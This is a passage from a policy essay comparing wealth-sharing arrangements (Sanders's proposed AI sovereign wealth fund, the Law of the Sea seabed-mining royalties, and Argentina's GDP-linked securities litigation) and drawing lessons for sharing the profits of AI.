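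The fund could instead sell shares, though it is unclear whether the commission could do so by choice. The bill's text only prevents a payout from *requiring* a sale, although Roll Call reported that the fund would not be allowed to sell. If the fund sold 5% of its holdings every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 18% after 20 years, and it would lose most of its votes. Avi-Yonah warns that there may ultimately be no revenue left. That seems too pessimistic, since the fund would earn more from sales each year as long as share prices rose by more than about 5.3% a year.

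Basing the payment on market prices also makes it unsteady for households that depend on it. The bill averages prices over only 12 months, so a crash would soon cut the payout. Alaska's oil fund, one of the bill's models, paid residents $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,312 a year later. The Treasury would choose how to value shares that do not trade.

In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that AI companies' valuations rest on an expected transfer of wealth from labour to capital. If they are right, one good reason to tie the payout to share prices is that it would tend to be largest when people were losing the most wages. But Sanders also expects the commissioners to oppose decisions that would cause widespread job losses. If they succeeded, they would protect wages but lower the share prices on which the payout depends.

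Even if the fund had plenty of cash, nobody would be entitled to a payment. The bill's summary promises to "guarantee" that AI's economic benefits improve everyone's lives, but the bill only authorises Congress to appropriate 5% a year. Congress would have to pass another law to spend the money and could choose to spend none. It could also spend the money on health care it already funds and cut the existing funding by the same amount. The 5% is therefore closer to a maximum than a minimum. To set a minimum, the drafters could have required the Treasury to pay a fixed fraction of the fund's income directly to residents unless Congress voted to stop it.

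### Company proposals and control over capital

The bill cites AI companies' proposals as evidence that the industry supports a public fund. OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic has proposed "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI". Neither quoted passage specifies a percentage, who would hold the voting rights or when payments would start. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested a tax-funded basic income or capital accounts for everyone if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

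Fortune (2026) cited a report that talks between AI firms and the Trump administration centred on companies voluntarily handing over shares. Companies that hand over shares voluntarily can set the terms. According to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026), Sanders described the rival approach as offering "5% of our profits back into the government".

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an article for the research group Epoch AI, arranges such proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income. The examples in the last column are not from the article.

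| Arrangement | What citizens control | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing; owners choose what to give | Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund |
| Universal basic income | Their vote for the lawmakers who tax and pay | Amodei's tax-financed income |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same vote, and the state also votes as a shareholder | Sanders's bill |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, with votes and dividends | Amodei's capital accounts |
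| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares and a device that can shut down some of the machines | None |

OpenAI's "stake" for every citizen could describe either a state fund or personal shares.

Trammell and Ho explain that control might matter more than the size of the payment because a basic income depends on the state continuing to pay people whose labour it no longer needs. Workers who can strike have some leverage over governments and employers, and the kill switch is an extreme way to replace that leverage. Trammell and Ho also give the opposing argument that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, including the elderly and the disabled, and could do so indefinitely.

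In Grossman and Hart's theory, the owner fills the gaps in a promise by deciding whatever the contract leaves open. Under Sanders's bill, the commission would hold half the votes, enough to block most decisions that need a majority but not enough to force a company to pay dividends. Citizens would still depend on Congress for every payment. If they owned shares directly, they would receive dividends without waiting for a new law, but millions of small shareholders would find it harder to act together than seven commissioners would. A fund could combine both advantages by voting all the shares as a block while giving each resident a legal right to the dividends on an equal part.

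### Objections to public ownership

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) that the government could not be neutral as a major shareholder in AI companies, because it already regulates them, buys from them and can prosecute them. He compares it to a referee with a financial stake in the teams. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, worries that a fund might protect AI companies from regulation and competition. If every household's annual payment depended on AI share prices, a politician who proposed a costly safety rule would also be proposing to cut that payment.

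Avi-Yonah reports Baker's reply that the government already has a stake in every company through the 21% corporate tax. It does, but the tax gives it no shareholder votes, and few voters watch the tax. Non-voting shares would remove some of the conflict but leave private owners in charge of every decision that affects the fund's value.

DeHaven also rejects Norway and Alaska as precedents, because those governments already owned or controlled the oil that filled their funds. Under the bill's reasoning, AI is a public resource too, because its value comes from humanity's collective knowledge. If that argument holds, it supports paying people everywhere, but the bill pays only Americans.

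Other critics focus on how the commission would vote. Its five goals are worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They do not include the value of the fund or the size of the payments, and the commission's directors could act against a company's financial interests without liability. Reason's conclusion that such companies could hardly remain profitable overstates the risk, because solvency is one of the goals and private shareholders would keep half the votes. But the commission could lower the payments for years to pursue the other four goals without breaching its duties.

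The American Action Forum adds that placing directors with the same goals on the boards of competing companies could lead those companies to act together. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but the group doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when every director has the same instructions.

In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) would prefer that more people own shares privately. This would avoid the conflict of interest but would do little for people with no savings, unless someone gave them the shares.

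In a June 2026 survey cited in Schena's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026), about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Sanders's bill to do this went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, but BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) recorded no further progress by mid-August. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Unless both houses pass it before their term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

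## The law of the sea: sharing rules for seabed mining before any mining

Sanders's bill would tax companies that already exist, whereas the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea set out how to share the proceeds of mining metals from the deep ocean floor before that industry had sold anything. By early December 2026, commercial mining of the international seabed had not begun, and governments had long since dropped most of the financial terms.

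Odunton (2012) traces the regime to a speech that Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, gave at the United Nations on 1 November 1967. Potato-shaped nodules about five kilometres down were then attracting interest for their metals, mainly nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Companies from eight countries formed consortia and got as far as pilot mining, according to the review *Deep-ocean polymetallic nodules as a resource for critical materials*. One enthusiast predicted in 1977 that full production would begin within five to ten years.

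The negotiators knew they were guessing. According to the record of the United Nations' *114th Plenary meeting* (1979), Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed mining, reported to delegates that the committee was writing rules for a subject without precedent "on the basis of assumptions which might prove to be wrong".

### Detailed terms for an expected boom

The Convention declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its minerals, "the common heritage of mankind". All rights in the minerals belong to humanity as a whole, and a new body, the International Seabed Authority, acts on its behalf. The Authority must share the financial benefits equitably, with particular regard to developing countries. The Convention left an Assembly, in which every member has one vote, to decide how much each country would receive. The Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention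 and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) shows the 1982 wording alongside later changes.

Other terms were far more exact. To protect developing countries that mined the same metals on land, Article 151 limited seabed output for up to 25 years, starting five years before commercial production began. The limit depended on the trend in world nickel consumption. Seabed miners could supply all the growth in consumption from the five years before production, plus 60% of the growth after that.

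Suppose the world used 1 million tonnes of nickel in the year before the period began, and consumption grew by 3% a year. Ten years later, the ceiling would be about 270,000 tonnes, made up of all the growth from the first five years (159,000 tonnes) and 60% of the growth from the next five (185,000 tonnes). The Convention reserved 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining arm, and capped every other operation at 46,500 tonnes. That would leave room for about five other mines of the maximum size.

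The formula adjusted automatically to growth in the nickel market, but it depended on nickel remaining the right measure. It also tied the output of copper, cobalt and manganese to the permitted output of nickel. If nickel consumption had shrunk while demand for cobalt soared, the ceiling would have barred new mines that could have supplied the cobalt.

A mining contractor would pay $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year from the start of its contract. Once production began, it would have a year to choose between two ways of paying.

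| Method | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Production charge only | 5% of the metals' market value, for ten years | 12% |
| Combined method: production charge | 2% of market value, until the mine recovers its development costs with 10% interest | 4% |
| Combined method: share of profit up to a 10% return on investment | 35% | 40% |
| Combined method: share of profit between a 10% and a 20% return | 42.5% | 50% |
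| Combined method: share of profit above a 20% return | 50% | 70% |

Suppose a mine cost $1 billion to develop, sells $1 billion of metals a year and makes an annual profit of $250 million. Under the production charge alone, it would owe $50 million in an early year and $120 million in a later one. Under the combined method, it would owe $122.5 million and $165 million. In an early year without profit, however, it would owe $20 million under the combined method instead of $50 million. Contractors would presumably have chosen the method they expected to cost less.

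The drafters also anticipated some of the accounting tricks that the Windfall Clause leaves open. A company that both mined and refined could try to report its profit at the refinery, where the Authority had no claim. The Convention therefore treated at least 25% of such a company's net profit as mining profit if it produced three metals. The company could deduct interest only if the Authority approved its borrowing as reasonable.

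Miners also had to supply their technology to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" if the Enterprise could not buy suitable technology on the open market. If another firm owned the technology and refused to promise access, the miner could not use it. An arbitrator could decide whether the miner's offer was fair, and if it was not, the miner had 45 days to improve it.

### A review conference that depended on production

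The drafters planned to correct any mistakes at a review conference. Article 155 scheduled it for 15 years after commercial production began, when delegates would ask whether the system had benefited humanity and shared the proceeds fairly. Nobody began production, so the 15 years never started. The clause did not survive, but if it had and mining began in 2030, the conference would meet in 2045, 63 years after the drafters finished.

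The clause therefore could not deal with what went wrong, a long delay in mining. The technology duty had a similar flaw, because it was to expire ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production, and the Enterprise never began. Article 154 was safer because it required a general review every five years from the Convention's entry into force, whether or not anyone was mining. An AI agreement that scheduled its only review for 15 years after the arrival of AGI would repeat the mistake in Article 155.

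A review clause also has to specify what happens if the review ends without agreement. The draft that United Nations delegates debated in 1979 provided for a moratorium on new mining. That would have favoured countries with no plans to mine, since they could have brought it about by refusing to agree. If the old terms had continued instead, the miners would have had little reason to accept higher payments.

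The final text used a third method. If the conference failed to agree within five years, three-quarters of the members could adopt amendments, which would bind every member once three-quarters had ratified them. A country with a mining industry could therefore be bound by terms it had voted against. However, the amendments could not affect existing contracts, so a company that signed a long contract before the review could have kept the old terms for decades. Another United Nations document from the negotiations treats the length of early contracts and the powers of the conference as linked problems.

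### How the 1994 Agreement replaced rules with standards

Most commercial activity had stopped by the early 1980s because metal prices were low, according to *Deep-ocean polymetallic nodules as a resource for critical materials*. Industrial countries stayed out of the Convention. The United States, Britain and West Germany did not sign it at first, and others signed but did not ratify. They objected to the cost and bureaucracy of the seabed system, including the Enterprise. A restricted 1991 paper, *Background Paper concerning the difficulties raised at the last Informal Consultation*, notes that member states were to provide half of the Enterprise's initial funds.

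The UN Secretary-General opened informal talks in 1990. They led directly to the 1994 Agreement, according to the International Seabed Authority's *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (2002). That agreement overrides the 1982 text wherever the two conflict.

| Subject | 1982 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Ceiling tied to nickel consumption | No ceiling; "sound commercial principles" |
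| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of the contract | Due only once production starts; the Authority's Council sets the amount |
| Charges and profit shares | Fixed percentages | "Fair" to both sides and within the range for similar mining on land |
| Technology | Miners must supply it to the Enterprise | The Enterprise seeks it on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Review | Conference 15 years after first production | The Assembly may hold a review at any time if the Council recommends it |

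The common heritage principle, the duty to share benefits equitably and the five-yearly review all survived, as did a procedure for dividing mining sites. A company applying for a site must propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses which half to keep for the Enterprise or developing countries. This works even if nobody knows what the nodules will be worth, because an applicant that makes one half poorer may end up with it. An AI company could similarly divide a block of computing capacity in two and let the beneficiaries' trustee choose a half.

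The new payment terms are a standard, but a much more specific one than "a fair share". An interpreter can look up what governments charge for mining nickel or copper on land, and the benchmark changes with those charges.

The 1994 terms also favour the miners in how they handle revised payments and compensation. When the Authority revises its payment system, a company with an existing contract can choose whether to accept the changes, and will presumably accept only those that save it money. Developing countries that lose income because of seabed mining can receive help from a fund, but the fund's money comes from voluntary contributions and whatever remains of miners' payments after the Authority covers its running costs. A country whose export prices fell in the first year of mining might find the fund almost empty. A fund for workers displaced by AI would have the same problem if it depended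 entirely on later AI profits.

### Article 82: a simple percentage that nobody has yet paid

The Convention contains a second sharing scheme, for oil, gas and minerals that countries extract from their own continental shelves more than 200 nautical miles from shore. The scheme takes up four short paragraphs in the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *United Nations convention on the law of the sea*. The coastal state owes nothing for a site's first five years of production. In the sixth year it owes 1% of the value or volume produced at the site, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7%, then stays there. Developing countries that are net importers of the mineral are exempt. The Authority distributes the payments to member states, taking into account the needs of developing countries.

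The 1994 Agreement did not change those percentages, but no project has yet triggered them. The first is likely to be Bay du Nord, an oil field about 500 kilometres off Newfoundland, according to CP24's *Ottawa agrees to cover Bay du Nord oil project's UN fees* (2026). The project has all its government approvals, and its main owner, the Norwegian company Equinor, expects to decide early in 2027 whether to go ahead, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bay du Nord deepwater oil project clears final regulatory hurdle* (2026). Equinor (2026) expects the first oil in 2031, so the first payment would relate to production in about 2036.

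An estimate of $1 billion in total payments has circulated since Equinor was still called Statoil. According to gCaptain, it assumed 400 million barrels sold at $80 each over 15 years. If output were the same every year, annual sales would be about $2.1 billion. The yearly payment rates add up to 49%, so payments would total $1.05 billion, or 3.3% of the oil's value. But oil fields often produce most in their early years. If 60% of the oil came out in the five payment-free years and the rest evenly over the next ten, the total would fall to about $630 million.

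Even this short rule leaves important terms undefined, including "value" and "site". The $1 billion estimate is based on the assumption that value means gross revenue. Equinor may later connect neighbouring discoveries to the same production vessel, and Canada could argue that each one is a new site with its own five years without payments.

Canadians argued most about who would bear the cost. In the *Alberta Law Review*, Alexandra Terrell considered whether the company, the province or the federal government should pay. The treaty binds Canada, which could have passed the bill on to the oil companies. The offshore regulator had warned bidders about the obligation. In March 2026, however, the federal government confirmed that it would pay, even if the cost reached $1 billion. Danielle LaBrash of the International Institute for Sustainable Development told CP24 that this was a subsidy from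 Canadians to an international oil company.

Other countries would receive the same amount whoever paid. But the payment was supposed to come from the wealth a new resource created, and it will now come from taxpayers, whether or not they share in that wealth. If a government signed a treaty to share its AI companies' profits, those companies could lobby it to make taxpayers pay instead. To prevent this, the treaty would have to require the government to collect the money from the companies.

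### The unfinished mining code and the American route

The Authority still has to turn the 1994 standard into royalty rates for nodules in international waters. Its members had not adopted regulations for commercial mining by October 2026 (Mathlouthi, 2026, *The plume carries no flag*). An earlier draft published by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, would charge a royalty on ore from the start of commercial production. No such royalty was in force by December 2026, and there was no commercial production.

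Two contractors, NORI and TOML, have also challenged the Authority's discretion in the first contentious case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an international court for disputes about seabed mining. The case concerns the legal limits of that discretion, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

Both contractors belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that is also trying to mine without the Authority's permission. The United States never ratified the Convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. The Metals Company applied under that law in 2025 through an American subsidiary. The US government certified its exploration application, and conservation groups sued over the certification in September 2026 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International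 Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). Mathlouthi writes that the United States has already begun to license commercial mining, but in November the company was still waiting for its exploration licence and recovery permit and expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Other companies have followed, including Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

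Canada is a member of the Convention, so the case shows that a company from a country inside a sharing scheme can seek a licence outside it. Even perfect enforcement of the Convention would not prevent this if the enforcer could act only against members and their contractors.

Mathlouthi argues that general international law requires every country, including those that haven't joined the Convention, to prevent pollution from seabed mining and assess its effects beforehand. Those duties are separate from the bargain over who gets the minerals. If Mathlouthi is right, a country outside the Convention may have to protect the ocean without having to share its mining revenue.

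Members can put pressure on outsiders through Article 137, which forbids them to recognise anyone's claim to seabed minerals obtained outside the system. If the 169 member states refused to let such metals into their markets, the miners would have far fewer buyers, but this would do little to stop a company that could refine and sell its metals in the United States. Similarly, countries in an AI agreement could close their markets to companies that refused to share, but a company that no longer needed foreign customers could ignore them.

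### A wrong forecast or a missing agreement

One explanation for the collapse of the 1982 terms is that the drafters fixed too much detail based on a bad forecast. The 1994 text mentions "the prolonged delay in commercial deep seabed mining". Some terms did depend on mining starting early. A company that waited 30 years to mine would have paid $30 million in annual fees, and the review conference could not meet until long after production began.

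The central payment terms, however, did not depend on the date. A charge of 5% of the metals' value could start in 2030 as easily as in 1990. The profit shares rose with the return on investment, and the Convention adjusted money amounts for inflation. Nobody ever applied the percentages to a working mine, so there is no evidence of whether they were too high or too low.

The other explanation is that the countries able to mine had never agreed to share on those terms, and were already objecting when a mining boom still seemed possible. At the 1979 United Nations meeting, Japan's delegate called the financial obligations too high and opposed compulsory technology transfer to developing countries. West Germany's delegate criticised the output limits and said the voting rules were unacceptable to many delegations.

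This second explanation seems stronger. If the boom had come in the 1980s, the United States could have licensed its companies under its own law, and they would have paid nothing under the 1982 terms. But the failed forecast probably made the 1994 compromise easier. With no mining in prospect, developing countries gave up only a distant hope of income. Without the industrial countries, they would also have had to pay for the new institutions themselves. The agreement's preamble (on EUR-Lex) gives both reasons: "political and economic changes" and the wish for universal participation.

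Removing the detail did not persuade every country to join. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, which met most American objections to the mining terms, but the Senate never approved either the Agreement or the Convention. Vaguer terms can help win over reluctant payers, but they do not guarantee that those payers will join.

The 1994 negotiators tried to prevent an agreement that the paying countries had not joined. According to the text reproduced by i-law, the new terms needed the consent of at least seven countries from a list of those involved in early seabed exploration, including five developed countries. An AI treaty could likewise be written to take effect only when the countries with most of the world's advanced computing power had joined. But those countries could then hold out for a smaller share of the payments, since the treaty could not start without them.

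## Argentina's GDP-linked securities: a debtor that publishes the measure of its own debt

Unlike the seabed royalties, Argentina's GDP-linked securities produced payments, about $10 billion in all. Argentina had promised creditors extra money if its economy grew faster than expected. The amount depended on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, and Argentina's own statistics office calculated that figure. The office changed its method in 2014, and the government then announced that it owed nothing for 2013. Investors were still pursuing the money in 2026.

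Argentina defaulted on more than $80 billion of debt in 2001, and in 2005 and 2010 it issued the securities to creditors who accepted new bonds in place of the defaulted ones. The High Court of Justice, in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (2023), traces the securities to a disagreement about forecasts. Argentina expected its economy to grow by 3% a year in the long run, while some creditors expected 4.5% or 5% and thought the country could afford to repay more. The securities let those creditors collect more if they were right. An AI company and a government that disagreed about how rich AI would make the company could make a similar deal.

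### How the securities paid

The Court of Appeal, in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024), sets out the terms. The contract contains a table with a "base case" figure for Argentina's GDP in every year from 2005 to 2034. Investors receive a payment for a given year only under three conditions:

- GDP is higher than the table's figure for that year.
- GDP has grown by a larger percentage since the previous year than the table's figure has.
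- Total payments over the security's life stay within 48% of its face value.

Early drafts had only the level condition. Negotiators added the growth condition because otherwise a few good years could lift GDP so far above the table that Argentina would keep paying through years of slow growth.

If a year meets the conditions, the holders share 5% of the amount by which GDP exceeds the table's figure for that year. The figures for 2012 and 2013, in billions of pesos at 1993 prices, show how this works.

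| | 2012 | 2013 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case in the contract | 361.1 | 372.8 | 3.2% |
| Actual GDP | 468.3 | 491.3 | 4.9% |

On these figures, 2013 meets both the level and the growth conditions. GDP is 118.6 billion pesos above the figure in the table, and 5% of that is 5.9 billion. The formula then converts this sum into 2013 prices and into euros, and calculates each holder's share.

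Argentina never published the 491.3 figure. According to Palladian Partners' *Application Notice* (2026), filed by the investors who sued, the High Court calculated it from official GDP for the first three quarters and an official index of economic activity for the fourth.

The contract left the calculations to Argentina's economy ministry. The results bound every holder unless the ministry acted in bad faith, committed wilful misconduct or made an obvious error.

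### How a new base year changes growth

To separate growth in output from changes in prices, statisticians often value every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Suppose a country produces 100 tonnes of wheat and 10 computers in one year, then 100 tonnes and 12 computers in the next. If a tonne cost $1 and a computer $10 in the base year, GDP rises from $200 to $220, or 10%. If the statisticians use a later base year, in which a tonne still cost $1 but a computer cost $2, the same output gives a rise from $120 to $124, or 3.3%, which is equally valid.

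When statisticians change the base year, which they call rebasing, they can also count products that the old method missed and adjust for improvements in quality. International guidance recommends rebasing every five to ten years, because old prices describe a changing economy less and less well.

In 2013 Argentina's statistics office, INDEC, which falls under the economy ministry, was still using 1993 prices to measure GDP, and an update was overdue. INDEC had started collecting data for a new base year in 2004, but new international standards and an outdated household survey delayed the work. From 2011 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) pressed Argentina to finish the update, mainly because it believed the old method overstated GDP.

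In March 2014 INDEC published GDP for 2013 at 2004 prices, and by September it put growth for that year at 2.93%, compared with 4.9% at 1993 prices. The gap was larger for 2008, when growth was 6.76% at 1993 prices and 3.10% at 2004 prices. Rebasing can also raise measured growth, as it did for 1958, from 2.68% at 1950 prices to 6.10% at 1960 prices.

The ministry compared the new growth figure of 2.93% with the 3.22% in the contract's table, and in December 2014 it announced that it would pay nothing because growth had fallen 0.29 percentage points short. Even on Argentina's method, GDP was still about 29% above the level in the table, but missing the growth condition by any amount cancels the whole payment.

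### Two readings of one clause

The drafters foresaw rebasing and wrote a clause for it, which the courts call the Adjustment Provision. Some adjustment was essential because the figures in the table were in 1993 pesos. Prices were much higher in 2004, and INDEC's broader definition of output added about another 27% to GDP.

The clause applies if INDEC uses a base year other than 1993 "at any time". It multiplies the table's figure for each year by the ratio of GDP for "such" year at the new prices to GDP for "such" year at 1993 prices. The parties disagreed about which year "such" meant.

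| | Argentina's reading | The investors' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustments to the table | One at each rebasing | A new one every year |
| Year used in the fraction for 2013 | 2012 | 2013 |
| Growth required in 2013 | 3.22% | About 1.3% |
| Growth achieved at 2004 prices | 2.93% | 2.93% |
| Payment for 2013 | None | About €1.3 billion |
| Need for GDP at 1993 prices | Ends after the first rebasing | Continues until 2034 |

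Under Argentina's reading, every figure in the table rises by the same proportion, so the table's growth rates don't change. For the investors' reading, let *B* be the table's figure for a year, *O* that year's GDP at the old prices and *N* its GDP at the new ones. The adjusted figure is then *B* × *N*/*O*. GDP at the new prices exceeds the adjusted figure when *N* > *B* × *N*/*O*, which simplifies to *O* > *B*. The new statistics cancel out of the growth condition in the same way, so under this reading the securities pay exactly when they would have paid if INDEC had never rebased.

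Argentina objected that this made the clause pointless, because the contract could simply have required 1993 prices throughout. The Court of Appeal replied that many contracts could be worded differently to the same effect.

### Why the English courts sided with the investors

Four funds sued over the euro securities, which English law governs. In April 2023 the High Court ruled for them and ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion to all holders. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in June 2024.

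Both courts relied mainly on the wording. The Court of Appeal read "at any time" as describing a continuing situation, so the clause applies in every year after a rebasing. "Such" year naturally means the year whose payment is in question, and the clause never mentions the year before the change. The fraction also refers to "constant 1993 prices" for the whole life of the securities, whereas Argentina's reading would have replaced "1993" with 2004 after a second rebasing. As a fallback, Argentina asked the judges to correct the clause by inserting three new phrases, but English courts make such corrections only when the mistake and its remedy are obvious.

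Argentina had a serious case. The Court of Appeal accepted that Argentina's reading made good commercial sense and was preferable in several respects. The experts agreed that rebasing was meant to make GDP more accurate, and that no statistics office in the world had kept an obsolete series going, which the investors' reading required. The investors had also accused Argentina of producing the 2014 data in bad faith, but the High Court did not decide that question because it did not need to.

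Argentina warned that it might have to pay during a recession. Its expert imagined a year in which GDP fell by 10% at 2004 prices but rose by 3.3% at 1993 prices. The court was not persuaded, because that gap was almost four times as large as any gap between two of Argentina's price series since 1950.

The judges gave more weight to the risk of manipulation. INDEC already had 2013 figures at 1993 prices for three quarters and could have produced the fourth. If it had done so and rebased from 2014, Argentina would have owed the payment. English law would have stopped Argentina from choosing the rebasing date irrationally or for an improper purpose, but Argentina could still have chosen, among several reasonable dates, the one that saved it money.

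Argentina also pointed to presentations its officials had given to investors before 2005. The court refused to consider them, because people who bought the securities years later could not be expected to have seen them. It did consider the views of Guillermo Nielsen, the finance secretary who had led the restructuring. In 2014, after leaving office, he had said publicly that the securities should pay, and his calculation followed the investors' reading. A court that took the same approach to a promise of AI wealth to future generations might ignore what the company's founders said at the launch and look only at the document.

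### A different result in New York

Argentina also issued dollar securities with the same terms under New York law. Their holders have done much worse, but not because American judges read the Adjustment Provision differently. *S&C Wins Dismissal of Bondholder Claims Against Argentina* (2020), by Argentina's lawyers Sullivan & Cromwell, describes the early dismissal of a $61 million claim by the hedge fund Aurelius Capital, which was left free to try again. Sullivan & Cromwell reported that in 2024 a judge rejected claims by six funds for $650 million because the funds had not met the conditions of a "no-action clause".

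That clause stops holders from suing on their own unless they have first gone through the trustee, a bank that represents all of them. It exempts suits for principal or interest. The Second Circuit, in *Argentine GDP-Linked Securities Litigation* (2025), held that payments on these securities were neither, since they were not repayments of a loan and might never fall due. The exemption therefore did not apply, and the appeals court did not decide whether Argentina owed anything for 2013.

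The exception came from a general agreement that also covered ordinary bonds, and it did little for holders of the new GDP-linked securities. A promise to share AI wealth could have the same defect if its drafters copied standard terms about who may sue.

The New York dispute continued after the appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Argentina Fails to Stop Suit Over GDP-Linked Securities Payments* (2025) reported that the trustee could continue a suit alleging at least $5 billion in missed payments, but that the judge had removed the hedge funds from it. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, she also dismissed the trustee's claims for 2014 to 2016.

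In January 2026 the funds sued again, saying they had now met the clause's conditions, including a written request to the trustee from at least 25% of the holders (Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities*, 2026). Hedge funds can organise such a request, but a quarter of a country's population probably could not.

### Argentina's new figures for the old method

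The High Court awarded money for 2013 and also ordered Argentina to publish GDP at 1993 prices, because the investors' reading requires that figure every year. Argentina had to use a method "as close as possible" to the one INDEC had used from 2006 to 2012. The precise payment formula therefore came to depend on a standard that requires judgment, and Argentina, the debtor, was the first to apply it.

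INDEC published the new series in 2024 and 2025. It puts GDP for 2013 at 429.2 billion pesos, more than 12% below the 491.3 billion that the court had found. Palladian Partners and the other funds point out that this would mean the economy shrank by more than 8% in 2013, which Argentina has never claimed. They also argue that the growth rates after 2013 are almost identical to those in the 2004 series, as if INDEC had lightly modified that series instead of continuing the older one.

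Because Argentina's series starts lower, its GDP was below the table in 2021 and 2022, the only years in which its figures show enough growth for a payment. On those figures, Argentina owes nothing for any year from 2014 to 2024. If the series started from the court's figure and grew at the rates Argentina published, GDP would be above the table in 2017, 2021 and 2022. The funds say that growth was also sufficient in 2017, citing a private index of economic activity. Their lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, estimate the claim for those three years at €1.58 billion including interest (*Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants*, 2026).

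According to the funds, Argentina defends its series as the most accurate measure available, citing long-standing worries that the 1993 method overstated growth. That may be true, but the order was to reproduce the old method, including any faults. Argentina has also refused to hand over the working files that show how INDEC built the series.

A perfect AI enforcer would not have settled this dispute. If told to apply the formula to INDEC's published figures, it would have paid nothing for 2014 to 2024. To settle it, the enforcer would have needed the authority to reject a published figure and the raw data to calculate a better one. The delegation models leave out Argentina's power to change the measure itself.

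Ordinary enforcement has also been slow. After the English appeals ended in October 2024, the Buenos Aires Times reported in *Milei officials rage at opponents as UK court rules against Argentina* that the country had 45 days to pay. The trustee has collected about €314 million from a bank guarantee. By March 2026 Argentina still owed about €1.6 billion for 2013, and interest was accumulating.

In 2025, holders asked American courts to recognise the English judgments, a step towards seizing assets in the United States, Campos reported for Reuters. In June 2026, Argentina completed a settlement with other creditors that the IMF had wanted before talks on this debt resumed (Maza, 2026, *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente*). The following month, Noticias y Protagonistas reported that the economy minister had called the matter a legal problem, not a financing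 one, and that the analyst Sebastián Maril had answered that a final judgment is simply a debt (*Sebastián Maril*, 2026).

### When one false number lowers one debt and raises another

Argentina's statistics were in dispute well before 2014. From 2007 INDEC published inflation rates far below most independent estimates. This saved the government money on bonds whose value rose with official inflation. But it could also raise the cost of the GDP-linked securities, because statisticians use price indexes to separate real growth from price increases, so understating inflation can overstate growth.

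Suppose the money value of a country's output rises by 22% in a year and prices rise by 20%. Real growth is 1.7%, too low to trigger a payment on the GDP-linked securities. If the government reports inflation of only 17%, measured growth becomes 4.3%, above the 3.22% required for 2013. The government saves 3 pesos on every 100 pesos of inflation-linked debt but may have to pay the holders of the GDP-linked securities. The distortion is smaller in practice because statisticians measure some output directly, for example by counting tonnes of grain.

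If the IMF was right that the old method overstated GDP, Argentina may have paid investors for some growth that never happened. The correction then cost investors money, even if INDEC made it honestly.

Drafters can sometimes use conflicting incentives of this kind. If a company owes the public a share of the same profit figure that it reports to investors, understating the figure will also hurt its share price. But this protects the public only if the company would lose more by understating the figure than it would save. Argentina kept publishing low inflation figures while it was making growth-linked payments, perhaps because it saved more on its inflation-linked debt than it lost on those payments.

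### Choosing a measure for an economy that AI has changed

AI could make the choice of base year matter far more than it did in Argentina. Suppose AI services account for $10 of every $100 of output. Over the next year, the quantity of AI services rises tenfold, their price falls by 99%, and all other output shrinks by 5%. GDP rises by 85.5% when measured at the old prices but falls by 4% at the new ones. These results differ by almost 90 percentage points, compared with the 13.3-point gap that the Court of Appeal found too extreme to worry about.

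In that year, the promise would require a huge payment if it were tied to the old prices, even though AI companies' revenue had fallen by 90%, and might require nothing if it were tied to the new prices, even though people were receiving ten times as many AI services. Statistics based on old prices can also understate growth, because they leave out products that did not exist in the base year. The same choice would arise for the Windfall Clause if statisticians changed how they measure gross world product.

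Economists discussed the problem before Argentina issued its securities. Borensztein and Mauro suggested in 2004 that each payment should depend on the GDP estimate available on a fixed date, with no adjustment for later revisions. Borensztein later appeared as Argentina's expert in the English case. Also in 2004, the White House Council of Economic Advisers suggested that governments could keep calculating GDP by the old method until the contracts expired. Both proposals specify which GDP figure to use, but the debtor still produces that figure.

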